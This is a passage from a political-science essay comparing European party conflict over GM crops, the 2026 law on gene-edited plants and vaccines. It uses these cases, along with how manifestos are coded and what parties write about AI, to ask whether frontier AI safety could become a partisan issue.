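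Governments tolerated this because they could oppose a crop or abstain and let Brussels take the blame. In February 2014, 19 of the then 28 governments opposed growing a maize known as 1507 and only five supported it, but under the weighted voting used at the time, the 19 did not have enough votes to reject it. The Commission still withheld its approval.

Directive 2015/412, adopted in March 2015, was meant to get governments out of this position. A government can ask a company, through the Commission, to exclude the government's territory from an application to grow a crop. If the company refuses, the government can ban the crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or socio-economic effects, as long as these do not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. By 3 October 2015, the deadline for crops already approved or awaiting approval, 17 countries and four regions (Wallonia,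 Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) had opted out for all or part of their territory. They included countries governed by the radical left in Greece, Socialists in France, Christian democrats in Germany, liberals in Denmark and nationalists in Hungary.

The opt-out covers only the growing of GM crops, and only one, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, was grown commercially, almost all of it in Spain. Europe kept importing millions of tonnes of GM soy a year for animal feed. In October 2015 the European Parliament rejected, by 577 votes to 75, a Commission proposal to let countries also ban the use of imported GM food and feed. Many members thought the proposal would break up the single market.

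The approval procedure still works as it did before. On 29 June 2026 the Commission renewed permission to sell products from a GM maize. Days later the Parliament objected by 460 votes to 189, according to *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)* (2026) on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles official voting records. Such resolutions do not bind the Commission. Every Green and Left member who voted supported the objection, as did 90 per cent of the Socialists, 79 per cent of the ECR, 82 per cent of the Patriots and 96 per cent of Europe of Sovereign Nations. Most of the votes against came from the EPP and Renew.

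### Greens and nationalists on the same side

In Austria, opposition to GM crops became nearly a national consensus, as opposition to nuclear power had. The conservative-led province of Upper Austria tried in 2003 to ban GM crops throughout its territory, but the Commission and the EU's courts blocked the ban. No large national party saw an advantage in defending the crops, so the parties did not compete over the issue at elections.

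Italy is the clearest example of the coalition. Its agriculture minister in 2000 and 2001, Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, was a Green who opposed GM crops. His successor in Silvio Berlusconi's right-wing government, Gianni Alemanno, also opposed them. Alemanno belonged to the National Alliance, a party with roots in post-war neo-fascism. Pecoraro Scanio was concerned about ecological damage and corporate control, while Alemanno was concerned about the loss of Italian farming traditions and regional foods. Coldiretti, the largest farmers' organisation, agreed with both ministers.

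In 2006, under a government led by the nationalist-conservative Law and Justice party, Poland banned the sale of GM seed. It defended the ban before the EU's Court of Justice partly on Christian ethical grounds, and lost in 2009 because the judges were not convinced that ethics had been the ban's real purpose. In 2013 a government led by Law and Justice's main rival, the centre-right Civic Platform, banned the growing of MON 810.

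Hungary went furthest. A Socialist-led government banned MON 810 in 2005, and in 2006 all five parties in parliament supported a GM-free strategy. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz then wrote this goal into the constitution it adopted in 2011, which took effect in January 2012. Article XX guarantees a right to physical and mental health, and lists agriculture free of GM organisms among the means of securing it.

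These parties could combine their votes without governing together or even liking each other. A Green minister in one capital and a nationalist in another could each vote no in Brussels. The coalition was easy to hold together because its members only had to block proposals, which was much easier than agreeing on what European farming should look like.

### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

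The coalition lost its first big vote in June 2026, when the EU loosened its rules for plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs). NGTs are mostly tools such as CRISPR, which let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place. The Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the GM rules covered such plants (Bosse 2026, *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*), and the Commission proposed a separate law for them in July 2023.

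The law divides the plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). NGT-1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide cannot qualify. In *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, Meunier (2026) reports that the limit is 40 changes for soya, 80 for maize and 120 for wheat, and that an NGT-1 plant may contain no gene from an unrelated species in its final form. Meunier writes for Inf'OGM, a French outlet that campaigns against the technology.

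Companies can sell NGT-1 plants without the risk assessment and authorisation that GM crops need. They must label the seed, and the plants are listed in a public database, but food made from them carries no label and governments cannot ban their cultivation. Plants with more extensive changes, NGT-2, remain under the GM rules, which require labels and let governments ban cultivation. Organic farmers may use neither kind. The law applies from 2028.

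Governments came close to blocking the law. Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026) reports that 18 of the 27 supported it on 21 April. They represented 66.59 per cent of the EU's population, against the 65 per cent required, so losing one country the size of Sweden or Portugal would have defeated it. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, and Germany, Belgium and Bulgaria abstained. France had dropped its long-standing reservations. Italy and Poland, both leading opponents of the older GM crops, voted in favour.

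Five of the six opposing governments explained their positions in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on plants* (2026). All five complained about labelling. Croatia, Hungary and Slovenia also wanted more freedom for national governments, and Austria objected to patents that might drive small breeders out of the market. The make-up of these governments does not suggest a left-right divide. Croatia had a Christian democratic prime minister, Hungary had right-wing nationalists in power, Slovakia had left-wing nationalists, and Austria had a coalition of conservatives, social democrats and liberals.

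The European Parliament backed a version of the law on gene-edited plants by 336 votes to 238 at its first reading in April 2024, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2024). The Socialists and the ECR both split. Euractiv's *European Parliament adopts its position on gene-edited plants* reported a geographical split in an earlier vote that February, with many southern Socialists in favour and northern ones against, and eastern members of the ECR and EPP more hostile than their western colleagues. Of the Polish members who voted in April, 74 per cent opposed the law, compared with 23 per cent of the Spanish.

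By June 2026 the text no longer included the Parliament's ban on patents or its requirement to label food. The Socialists, Greens and Left tabled amendments to restore some of this. At second reading an amendment needs 361 votes, an absolute majority of all members, and if none reaches that number the Council's text passes unchanged. All the amendments failed, and on 17 June the Parliament's president declared the law approved. HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) records that one amendment failed by 269 votes to 357. It applied to the part of the text where the Socialists had proposed in committee to make companies supply methods for detecting NGT-1 plants, so the vote was almost certainly about detection.

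The table gives the share of each group's voting members, counting abstentions, who took the stricter side in the three votes.

| Group | NGT law, April 2024 | NGT amendment, June 2026 | GM maize, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 94% | 95% | 100% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 81% | 87% | 100% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 51% | 68% | 90% |
| Renew Europe | 8% | 16% | 41% |
| European People's Party | 18% | 5% | 35% |
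| European Conservatives and Reformists | 44% | 27% | 79% |
| Identity and Democracy (2024), Patriots (2026) | 8% | 22% | 82% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | (founded later) | 85% | 96% |

Among the Socialists, Greens and Left combined, 66 per cent took the stricter side in 2024 and 78 per cent in 2026. Among the groups to their right, the share barely changed, from 18 to 19 per cent. The gap grew from 48 to 59 points, a modest step towards a partisan division, although Europe of Sovereign Nations, the group furthest to the right, sided with the Greens. Some of the increase may not reflect a change of mind, because a Socialist who liked the 2024 text for its ban on patents had good reason to vote against the 2026 one.

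The argument changed most. Meunier reports that Christophe Clergeau, who led for the Socialists, attacked a "handful of agrochemical multinationals", while the EPP's negotiator, Jessica Polfjärd, asked members to choose "science and innovation". Left and right are used to arguing about patents and competitiveness, but they never were about foreign genes in food. Silvia Sardone, for the Patriots, said her group remained opposed to GM organisms but that NGTs were entirely different, and blamed the "environmental Taliban" for confusing the two. Three weeks later most of the group voted against the GM maize. The new category let nationalists support one kind of altered plant while still opposing the other.

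### Attention, distance and sorting

GM crops almost certainly fail the attention test. They received heavy newspaper coverage in 1999 and led activists and farmers to protest in the streets, but they were rarely a main subject of a national election campaign. As with nuclear power, the Manifesto Project has no category for them, so its data don't show their share of manifesto text. That share may have passed 1 per cent for Green parties in some years, but very probably did not for the large parties.

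Genetically modified crops also fail the distance test for most of the period. Greens opposed the crops nearly everywhere, but conservatives, social democrats and the radical right took different sides in different countries, and a government's nationality predicted its vote better than its ideology did. The Parliament's vote on new genomic techniques (NGTs) comes closest to passing, with the Left, Greens and most Socialists opposing the EPP, Renew and most of the ECR and Patriots, but the governments' vote two months earlier fails the test.

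There is less evidence on whether voters' views of GM crops follow their party, but it points the same way. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (Gaskell et al.), a report on an EU-wide survey, found that opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and that supporters were not a majority in any country. With opinion that lopsided, party can't explain much of it. The survey predates the argument over new genomic techniques (NGTs), and voters may since have begun to follow their parties on those.

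### How far AI resembles GM crops

AI most resembles GM crops in who might object to it. Like GM seed, powerful AI comes largely from a few big companies, and ordinary people cannot check experts' assurances about it. Greens can oppose it as a reckless experiment by big business, and nationalists or religious conservatives as a foreign intrusion on work and tradition. Such a coalition could win strict rules without any party campaigning on them.

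Opponents of AI would have fewer ways to block it than opponents of GM crops had. A GM crop needs approval before anyone can sell it, and national governments vote on each one, so countries such as Austria and Hungary can vote no. Under the AI Act, a company can release a frontier model without a vote by governments, and the Commission alone enforces the rules for such models. AI also has no equivalent of the supermarkets that kept GM food off their shelves. Avoiding GM food cost shoppers almost nothing, because ordinary soy was available and the GM kind gave them no visible benefit, whereas hundreds of millions of people already choose to use AI.

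The economic interests also differ, since many European farmers gained from keeping GM crops out, while Europe's AI developers mostly want lighter rules for themselves. Writers, translators and illustrators are the closest match to the organic farmers, but their complaints about copyright and pay have little to do with AI safety.

Allowing national bans was a compromise that calmed the GM dispute, but it would work badly for severe AI risks. Hungary can keep GM maize out of its fields, but a national ban on an AI model would not protect it from a cyberattack or an engineered disease that someone prepared with a model released elsewhere. Governments that disagree about frontier models therefore could not settle the dispute by each setting its own rules.

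The most useful precedent may be the NGT law's division of one technology into two categories. The law eased the rules for plants that legislators thought less dangerous and kept stricter ones for the rest. In the same session, the Parliament also adopted the AI Omnibus (Fergurson and Sochacka, 2026, *Plenary round-up*). The Omnibus left the duties on frontier models in place, but it did not divide AI by danger in the same way, because it extended the deadlines for uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk. A party of the right could take a position on AI similar to Sardone's on plants, championing ordinary AI as good for industry while supporting hard limits on the most capable models.

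## Vaccines in European party politics

For decades European parties of left and right supported childhood vaccination and seldom discussed it. Patzina, Dietrich and colleagues found in *Populist Party Support and COVID-19 Vaccination* (2025) that by the autumn of 2021, supporters of Germany's AfD were 28 percentage points less likely than other Germans to have had a Covid vaccine. Greens and nationalists had been on the same side over GM crops, but the conflict over vaccines was between populist parties, which claim to represent ordinary people against a corrupt elite, and most of the established parties.

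### Distrust before Covid

People in Europe doubted vaccines before parties began to disagree over them. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published an article, since retracted, that linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. Britain's MMR vaccination rate fell from 92 per cent in 1995 to 79 per cent in 2003, well below the 95 per cent needed to stop measles from spreading. Some Conservatives demanded a separate jab for each disease, but no large party campaigned against the MMR vaccine.

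Kennedy (2019), in *Populist politics and vaccine hesitancy in Western Europe*, compared populist parties' vote share in the 2014 European Parliament elections across 14 countries with the share of people in a 2015 survey who disagreed that vaccines were important, effective or safe. The survey covered about 1,000 people per country. Countries with more populist voters tended to have more people who doubted vaccines. The correlation (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.79 for importance, 0.72 for effectiveness and 0.50 for safety, the last just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Kennedy argues that a deep distrust of elites and experts drives both populist voting and doubts about vaccines.

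Fourteen countries are too few for a regression to separate populism from other causes. National totals also can't show that populist voters are the ones who doubt vaccines, since a country could have many populist voters and many vaccine doubters who are different people. The list of populist parties is also broad, from Syriza on the Greek left to the National Front in France.

Stoeckel, Carter and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of vaccine hesitancy in Europe*, repeated Kennedy's comparison with data from 2019. The correlation fell to 0.13 across 28 countries and 0.44 across Kennedy's 14, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few countries the margins of error are very wide, so this weakens Kennedy's result without refuting it. Their data on 27,524 individuals are more useful. Vaccine hesitancy was higher among people who weren't worried by the rise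 of parties protesting against traditional elites, and among people who thought globalisation threatened their country's identity. Where people placed themselves on the left-right scale made little difference. The question about protest parties is an awkward measure of distrust, though, because someone who isn't worried by such parties may vote for one.

Stoeckel and colleagues also followed vaccination rates from 2002 to 2018 and found that they did not fall after populist parties gained support. If those parties had been putting people off vaccines, the rates should have dropped.

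Studies that interview the same people more than once give a better idea of whether distrust or low uptake comes first. *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions* (Conway-Moore, Birch and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 of them and found that distrust usually came before lower uptake. The largest followed 80,906 French adults from November 2020 to July 2021. Among those undecided about the Covid vaccine at the start, the odds of having had it by July were about 70 per cent higher for people who trusted the government throughout than for people who never did. People who came to trust the government during those months were about as likely to have had the vaccine as those who trusted it throughout. In a much smaller Polish study, trust in doctors in 2018 predicted attitudes to the Covid vaccine in late 2020, so at least some of the distrust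 predates the pandemic. Conway-Moore and colleagues rate the certainty of all this evidence as low or very low.

Distrust also varies by vaccine. *The Effect of Science-Related Populism on Vaccination Attitudes and Decisions* reports on a survey in Germany and Austria in May and June 2021. People hostile to scientific elites were less likely to have had the Covid or MMR vaccines, but just as likely as others to have had four less publicised ones, including those against tick-borne encephalitis and human papillomavirus. General suspicion seems to become opposition to a particular vaccine when people argue about that vaccine in public.

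### Italy

Vaccination became a party-political issue early in Italy. MMR vaccination had fallen from 90 per cent in 2013 to about 85 per cent by the middle of the decade, and measles cases rose from 840 in 2016 to about 5,000 in 2017. The centre-left government of Paolo Gentiloni responded with a decree in June 2017, which parliament made law at the end of July. The law raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from four to ten. Children under six without them could not attend nursery, and the parents of older children faced fines of €100 to €500. The Chamber of Deputies passed the law by 296 votes to 92. Forza Italia, Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right party, supported it from opposition, while the Five Star Movement and the League voted against.

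Some Five Star politicians had repeated the claim about autism, but the party's official position was that the state should recommend vaccines, not impose them. The League made a similar argument and could point to Veneto, a region it governed, which had dropped compulsory childhood vaccination in 2008 and relied on persuasion. Veneto challenged the 2017 law in the Constitutional Court and lost.

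Five Star and the League formed a government in June 2018. Later that month Matteo Salvini, the League's leader and now interior minister, called the ten vaccines useless and in many cases dangerous. In August the Senate voted to delay the nursery rule by a year. The law stayed in place, though Kennedy describes the vote as a repeal, and in September the coalition abandoned the delay after doctors and head teachers objected. Parents could vouch for their children's vaccinations until March 2019. When that concession ran out, Salvini asked for another, and Giulia Grillo, the Five Star health minister, refused. Beppe Grillo, the comedian who had co-founded Five Star, had by then signed a pro-vaccine pledge. Measles vaccination among two-year-olds rose from 87 per cent in 2016 to 94 per cent in 2019.

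Five Star ran the health ministry and would have had to answer for the next measles outbreak, which probably explains its change of position more than new evidence does. Salvini, who had no such responsibility, kept up the attack.

### Austria

In March 2020 the Freedom Party (FPÖ), Austria's radical right party and then in opposition, was the first to demand drastic measures against Covid. On 27 April it reversed its position and called for an end to the "Corona madness". Mellacher (2022), in *The Impact of Corona Populism*, treats this as a natural experiment, because the party's message changed abruptly while the group of people who had voted for it in the past did not. The data come from repeated surveys of about 1,500 Austrians each. Before the reversal, FPÖ voters and other Austrians had similar views of the health risks. Afterwards FPÖ voters were more likely to say the danger was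 low.

Unusually many FPÖ voters had also called the government's measures too lax, and unusually many had called them excessive. After the reversal, they largely shifted to calling them excessive. This is the best evidence here that a party's cue can come before its voters' opinions, though only four rounds of the survey predate the reversal, and falling case numbers that spring may have affected the two groups differently.

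When vaccines arrived, the FPÖ opposed vaccinating teenagers, the "green pass" that recorded a person's vaccination, and any vaccine mandate. By November 2021 only about 65 per cent of Austrians were fully vaccinated, a low figure for Western Europe. The government of conservatives and Greens announced compulsory vaccination for all adults, which no other EU country had done. On 20 January 2022 the lower house passed the law by 137 votes to 33. The Social Democrats and most of the liberal Neos, also in opposition, supported it, so the FPÖ was the only party in parliament that opposed it as a bloc.

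The law took effect on 5 February, with fines of up to €3,600 due to start in mid-March. On 9 March the government suspended it, because the milder Omicron variant had made it disproportionate. Parliament repealed it in July, before anyone had paid a fine. The health minister, Johannes Rauch, a Green, said compulsion had opened deep rifts and put off even people willing to be vaccinated.

Opponents of pandemic restrictions founded a new party, MFG (the initials stand for people, freedom and fundamental rights), in February 2021, nearly a year before the vote on the law. That September it won 6.2 per cent and three seats in the state parliament of Upper Austria. The FPÖ, which helped to govern that state, fell from 30.4 to 19.8 per cent, although its previous result came at the height of the 2015 refugee crisis. In January 2022, ten days after the vote on the law, MFG won 17 per cent in the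 small town of Waidhofen an der Ybbs. After the repeal it won only 2.8 per cent in Tyrol that September and about 0.5 per cent in Lower Austria in January 2023.

The FPÖ gained more than MFG and kept its gains. It rose from 14.8 to 24.2 per cent in Lower Austria and then entered a coalition there with the conservatives, who agreed to a €30 million fund for people harmed by the pandemic measures. In September 2024 it came first in the national election with 28.8 per cent, up from 16.2 in 2019. It is hard to say how much of that rise was due to vaccines. The party took the lead in national polls only around the end of 2022, months after the vaccine mandate was repealed, when inflation was above 10 per cent, and it campaigned heavily on immigration. Opposition to the mandate probably helped it recover from the scandal that had ended its last spell in national government. MFG was the issue entrepreneur,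 but the FPÖ, an established populist party, took over its voters once it adopted the same cause with more conviction.

### Parties in and out of government

In *Contesting Covid*, Rovny, Bakker and colleagues (2022) asked experts in June and July 2020 to place European parties on three questions about the pandemic, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Their analysis covers about 215 parties in 27 countries. Governing parties were more willing than opposition parties to contain the virus, enforce the rules and treat science as essential to policy. Parties on the economic left preferred containment to an open economy. On the cultural scale, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian (GAL) to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist (TAN), parties at the TAN end relied less on science. The gap on science between the two ends of this scale was about five points among opposition parties and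 about three among governing parties.

They found that, in mid-2020, parties at the TAN end were slightly more in favour of strict state enforcement, which suits an authoritarian outlook. Eighteen months later, several radical right parties were defending bodily freedom against the state. Ideology alone would not have predicted that change, and opposition to a particular government explains it better.

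The table sets out what seven populist or nationalist parties did about Covid vaccines.

| Party | In national government? | Conduct on Covid vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz (Hungary) | Throughout | Bought Russian and Chinese vaccines early; let employers require vaccination from November 2021 |
| Law and Justice (Poland) | Throughout | Ran the vaccination campaign; avoided a general mandate, which some of its own members opposed |
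| Five Star (Italy) | Throughout | Supported compulsion for health workers and the over-50s |
| League (Italy) | From February 2021 | Its ministers accepted both mandates while its leaders criticised them |
| Brothers of Italy | No | Opposed mandates and the green pass |
| FPÖ (Austria) | No | Opposed all compulsion |
| AfD (Germany) | No | Opposed compulsion; some leading members attacked the vaccines as dangerous |

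Fidesz and the FPÖ took opposite positions on compulsory vaccination, though they now sit in the same group in the European Parliament. It is harder to explain the League's position only by whether it was in government. *Resistance to COVID-19 vaccination and the social contract* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) reports a survey of 1,000 Italians in March 2022, when everyone over 50 had to be vaccinated and most people needed proof of vaccination to work. Among supporters of the League and Brothers of Italy, 12.4 per cent had not had a single dose, compared with 2 per cent of supporters of Forza Italia, which governed alongside the League but consistently backed the policy, and 1.5 per cent of supporters of left-wing parties.

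Leaders' statements therefore mattered more than whether their party was in the cabinet. But the survey can't rule out that people who refused the vaccine moved to parties that agreed with them. The highest refusal rate, 17.7 per cent, was among Italians who supported no major party, so refusal was associated with distance from party politics as much as with any party's message.

### What remained by 2025 and 2026

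Most Covid rules had ended by 2023, and the sharpest dispute over vaccines ended with them. Giorgia Meloni, who had called the Italian mandates a "regime of terror", became prime minister in October 2022. She ended the mandate for health workers two months early and later cancelled the over-50s' unpaid fines, but left the 2017 law on childhood vaccines alone. When a League senator tried to end compulsory childhood vaccination in 2024, the other governing parties would not support the change. In August 2025 her health minister appointed two vaccine sceptics to an advisory committee, then dissolved the committee within days after scientists protested.

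In Brussels the dispute shifted to trust in the Commission. In May 2025 an EU court ruled against the Commission for refusing to release text messages between Ursula von der Leyen and the head of the vaccine maker Pfizer. That July, Gheorghe Piperea, a Romanian nationalist, forced a vote of no confidence in her Commission, partly over the messages. The motion failed by 360 votes to 175. Most of the votes for it came from the radical right, but Brothers of Italy, now a governing party, did not support it.

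The clearest remaining divide among voters is in Germany. *Vaccination readiness and political party preference in Germany* (2025) found that AfD voters held different views on vaccination from everyone else. Supporters of other parties leaned towards hesitancy on only two questions, whether vaccination is a purely personal decision and whether they trusted pharmaceutical and medical institutions. Researchers know much less about whether the divide has spread to routine vaccines. Of the 16 studies in Conway-Moore and colleagues' review, 15 were about Covid.

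### Attention, distance and sorting

Vaccines passed the attention test only briefly. They must have taken up well over 1 per cent of debate in Austria in the winter of 2021–22 and in the Italian parliament in the summer of 2017. Elsewhere the share was smaller than the public controversy suggested. Patzina and colleagues found that only two of the 200 pages in the AfD's 2021 manifesto were about Covid, and only one sentence was about vaccination, which it said should stay voluntary. The AfD lost 2.3 points at that year's election, which *The Impact of COVID-19 on the Support for the German AfD* attributes to deep divisions among the party's supporters over the pandemic.

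The result of the distance test depends on whether it is applied to vaccination itself or to compulsory vaccination. No large party family opposed vaccination itself. The Western European radical right was fairly united against compulsory vaccination, but Fidesz supported it, as League ministers did at times. Mainstream parties were also divided. In April 2022 the Bundestag rejected compulsory vaccination for people over 60 by 378 votes to 296, with Christian Democrats and many Liberals voting against it alongside the AfD.

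Vaccines passed the sorting test more clearly than nuclear power or GM crops did, at least for a few years. Much of the AfD gap was associated with feeling that the pandemic measures threatened personal freedom and with feeling politically unrepresented. Differences in age, education and similar characteristics did not explain it. Being vaccinated or unvaccinated also became part of some people's identity. *Divided by the jab* (2024), which used an Austrian panel, found that political orientation was more closely linked to whether people identified with the vaccinated or the unvaccinated than to whether they had actually been vaccinated.

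### Was it compulsion or risk?

European parties argued mostly about compulsory vaccination. While vaccination was voluntary, parties had little to vote against, and sceptical voters could simply decline. Once a law excluded unvaccinated children from nursery or made unvaccinated adults liable to fines, every party had to take a position. The Veneto League, the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag and the AfD, in its manifesto, all objected to the duty, whatever they thought of the vaccine. In Portugal, a rough comparison, about 85 per cent of the population was fully vaccinated by October 2021 without a general mandate, and vaccines never became a serious party issue. However, Portuguese people already trusted vaccines more, so the lack of political conflict may explain the lack of a mandate more than the reverse.

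Beliefs about vaccine risk also mattered. The vaccine doubters in Kennedy's study already held their views by 2015, before the new Italian law and long before Covid, and AfD politicians who spread false claims about vaccine deaths were arguing about safety. A reasonable reading is that voters' distrust came first and compulsion gave opposition parties a respectable way to appeal to it.

The AI Act's safety duties fall on a handful of companies and require nothing of citizens. In that respect they resemble vaccine licensing rules, which populist parties seldom wanted to loosen. If anything, these parties complained that regulators were too close to the manufacturers. A party would find it much harder to invoke personal freedom against a rule that a frontier model must pass an inspection before release than against a fine for refusing a vaccine.

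That protection would weaken if the rules began to apply to users, for instance through identity checks for access to powerful models or penalties for running a banned one at home. Governments or employers could also force people to deal with AI systems, and nationalists in Romania already attack AI as something imposed on people. In that case, populists would demand stricter rules, though perhaps not ones aimed at catastrophic risks.

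The FPÖ's reversal is a less comforting precedent. It came in April 2020, before there was any vaccine to mandate, and it changed how dangerous the party's voters believed the virus was. Warnings about frontier AI are rather like warnings about a virus that few people have caught yet. Experts issue both, heeding them means accepting burdensome restraint, and most voters can't check them. Von der Leyen, whom the same parties already distrust over vaccines, is now one of the most prominent people in Europe warning about frontier AI.

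## What party manifestos say about AI

In Britain's 2019 election, the parties' manifestos barely mentioned AI. According to Tucker (2024), *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, nearly all the main parties had a pledge on it by 2024, but only Labour singled out the companies with the most powerful models. Manifestos elsewhere in Europe look similar. Parties have begun to write about AI, but very little of what they write is about AI safety.

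Manifestos are useful for the attention and distance tests because competing parties publish them at about the same time and on the same subjects. Speeches are more frequent, but a speech may commit only the person who gives it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) uses speeches to study the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments.

### How coders turn a manifesto into numbers

The Manifesto Project trains native-language coders, who first split each party's programme into quasi-sentences that each express one political idea. For example, they would split the invented promise "We will build public data centres and make companies test powerful AI models before release" into two quasi-sentences, because it contains two ideas.

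The coder then assigns each quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories, which are grouped into seven domains, such as Economy or Welfare and Quality of Life (Li and Fang 2026, *Right Domain, Wrong Code*). The data centres would probably go under Technology and Infrastructure, and the compulsory tests under Market Regulation. The project then divides the number of quasi-sentences in each category by the manifesto's total. If 45 of a manifesto's 1,500 quasi-sentences are coded as Market Regulation, that category's share is 3 per cent.

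These shares measure how much a party writes about a subject, and don't necessarily show which side it takes. Some categories do have a direction built in. *Additive manifesto decomposition* (2023) gives the example of the military, which has separate categories for positive and negative statements, while peace has only one because no party is against it. Category names can also mislead. Attia and Chudziak (2026) point out in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* that "Economic Goals" contains only general statements that fit no other economic category, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it.

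None of the 56 categories is for AI. The two halves of the invented promise would be grouped with statements about railways and consumer protection, and a warning that AI might escape human control would have no obvious category. Güttel notes in *Dimensions of Digital Futures* that the prominent datasets on party politics do not cover digitalisation or AI, so researchers who want to study these topics have to go back to the texts.

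The easiest way to find what party manifestos say about AI is to search for keywords, including "KI" in German and "IA" in French, Italian and Spanish. But a keyword search doesn't distinguish a sentence about data centres from one about engineered viruses. Hand coders can, but they are slow, so hand-coded studies usually cover only a few countries. Language models are fast enough to process every manifesto, though their accuracy is uneven.

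### From counts to positions

Suppose a researcher has found every statement about AI rules in a manifesto. *R* is the number of statements in favour of looser rules, and *L* is the number against them, meaning in favour of stricter ones. A common measure of the party's position, which Will Lowe and colleagues proposed in 2011, is:

position = ln(*R* + 0.5) − ln(*L* + 0.5)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means the party made equal numbers of statements on each side, and a positive score means it leans towards looser rules. The score depends more on the ratio of the two counts than on the length of the manifesto, so 20 statements against 10 score almost the same as 10 against 5. The formula includes 0.5 because many parties have no statements on one side, and zero has no logarithm.

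To measure how far apart a country's parties are, political scientists often use an index that Russell Dalton published in 2008. It gives large parties more weight than small ones:

polarisation = √( Σ *v* × ((*p* − *m*) / 5)² )

In this formula, *v* is a party's vote share in per cent, *p* is its position on a scale from 0 to 10, *m* is the average position weighted by votes, and Σ means the sum over all parties. The index is 0 if every party has the same position, and 10 if half the voters support parties at 0 and the other half parties at 10. The log position has no upper or lower limit, but 10 × (*R* + 0.5) / (*R* + *L* + 1) converts the same counts to the 0–10 scale, where a log position of zero becomes 5.

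The table applies both measures to four invented parties.

| Invented party | Vote share | For looser rules (*R*) | For stricter rules (*L*) | Log position | Position, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 20% | 1 | 9 | −1.85 | 1.4 |
| Social Democrats | 30% | 3 | 6 | −0.62 | 3.5 |
| Conservatives | 35% | 8 | 4 | +0.64 | 6.5 |
| Nationalists | 15% | 2 | 0 | +1.61 | 8.3 |

The weighted average position is 4.9. The Greens are about 3.5 points below it, so they contribute 20 × (3.5 / 5)², or 9.8. The Social Democrats contribute 2.2, the Conservatives 3.9 and the Nationalists 7.2. These add up to about 23, and the square root gives a polarisation score of 4.8, roughly halfway up the scale.

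This apparently substantial divide is sensitive to how single statements are coded. If a second coder read one of the Nationalists' two statements as a call for stricter rules, the Nationalists' log position would fall from 1.61 to zero and the polarisation score from 4.8 to 3.9. Recoding one Conservative statement the same way would move that party only from 0.64 to 0.31.

The Nationalists also get the most extreme score for looser rules, although they wrote less about the subject than any other party. This is because they wrote nothing in favour of stricter rules. Such scores will be common, since parties tend to write about the issues voters associate with them and avoid direct confrontation. *The rise of populism and the reconfiguration of the German political space* (2021) reports that very often only one side of an issue appears to a significant degree in a single election. A party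 that never mentioned AI rules would score zero, the same as a party that argued both sides equally, so researchers should leave out parties that don't mention the subject.

Dalton's index also does not measure how much attention parties give an issue. The four parties made 33 statements between them, which is 0.55 per cent of the text if their manifestos total 6,000 quasi-sentences. All 33 could be about software that ranks job applicants. Counting only statements about severe harm would leave even fewer, and most parties' positions would then depend on one or two sentences.

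### What the manifesto studies found

Parties wrote more about digital issues during the 2010s. Guglielmo (2024), in *Going Digital … But What For?*, attributes this finding to Koenig and colleagues, who argued that the increase spilled over from debates on economic growth and efficient public services. Guglielmo also cites their work as showing that parties increasingly diverged over how to balance growth against privacy and liberty. But Koenig titled a 2019 article comparing Ireland and Germany *Signs of convergence in party policies on digital technologies*, so the distance between parties probably depended on the country and the topic. Koenig's later chapter on AI in party competition reviews how salient and how polarised AI has been.

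Goldmann and Weissenbach, who found that AI reinforced existing divides at the 2024 European election, read the manifestos of major European parties and of national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland. These parties often presented AI as a transformative technology of the future, according to CAIS. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much attention AI received. But AI was not prominent in the campaign as a whole, so the manifestos are very unlikely to have devoted 1 per cent of their text to its most extreme risks.

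*EU Elections 2024* (2024), by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, compares the European parties' own manifestos from the same election. All the parties recognised AI's importance for Europe. The European People's Party wanted AI and computing centres, the Socialists and the Left wrote about good-quality jobs, and the Greens wanted to remove hate speech and discrimination from the internet. In this account, the closest any of them came to addressing severe harm was the liberals' call for rules on the use of digital technologies in war. By comparison, environmental policy took up about 6 to 15 per cent of the sentences in five of these manifestos. The radical right's Identity and Democracy group did not publish a manifesto, so the comparison leaves out many of the parties most hostile to the EU.

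*AI governance in the spotlight*, a study that hand-coded every party's manifesto for the 2023 Dutch national election, reports that most parties put little emphasis on AI, and that those with proposals were mostly reacting to past problems. Before the election, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Parties can draw on cases like that when they write about AI's harms, but loss of control over a frontier model has not caused a comparable scandal. This may be the most important reason AI safety is missing from manifestos, and it suggests that an accident would change them faster than expert warnings.

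Guglielmo's study covers digital platforms, such as those that organise gig work, and the data they collect. Guglielmo classified the manifestos of 25 parties in France, Germany, Italy and Spain by how far each party wanted to transform the digital economy and the use of digital technology in politics. The parties held six ideological positions between them, but most held one of three, which Guglielmo calls Platform Neoliberalism, Social Liberalism 4.0 and Platform Socialism. These correspond roughly to conserving, moderately reforming and transforming the present system.

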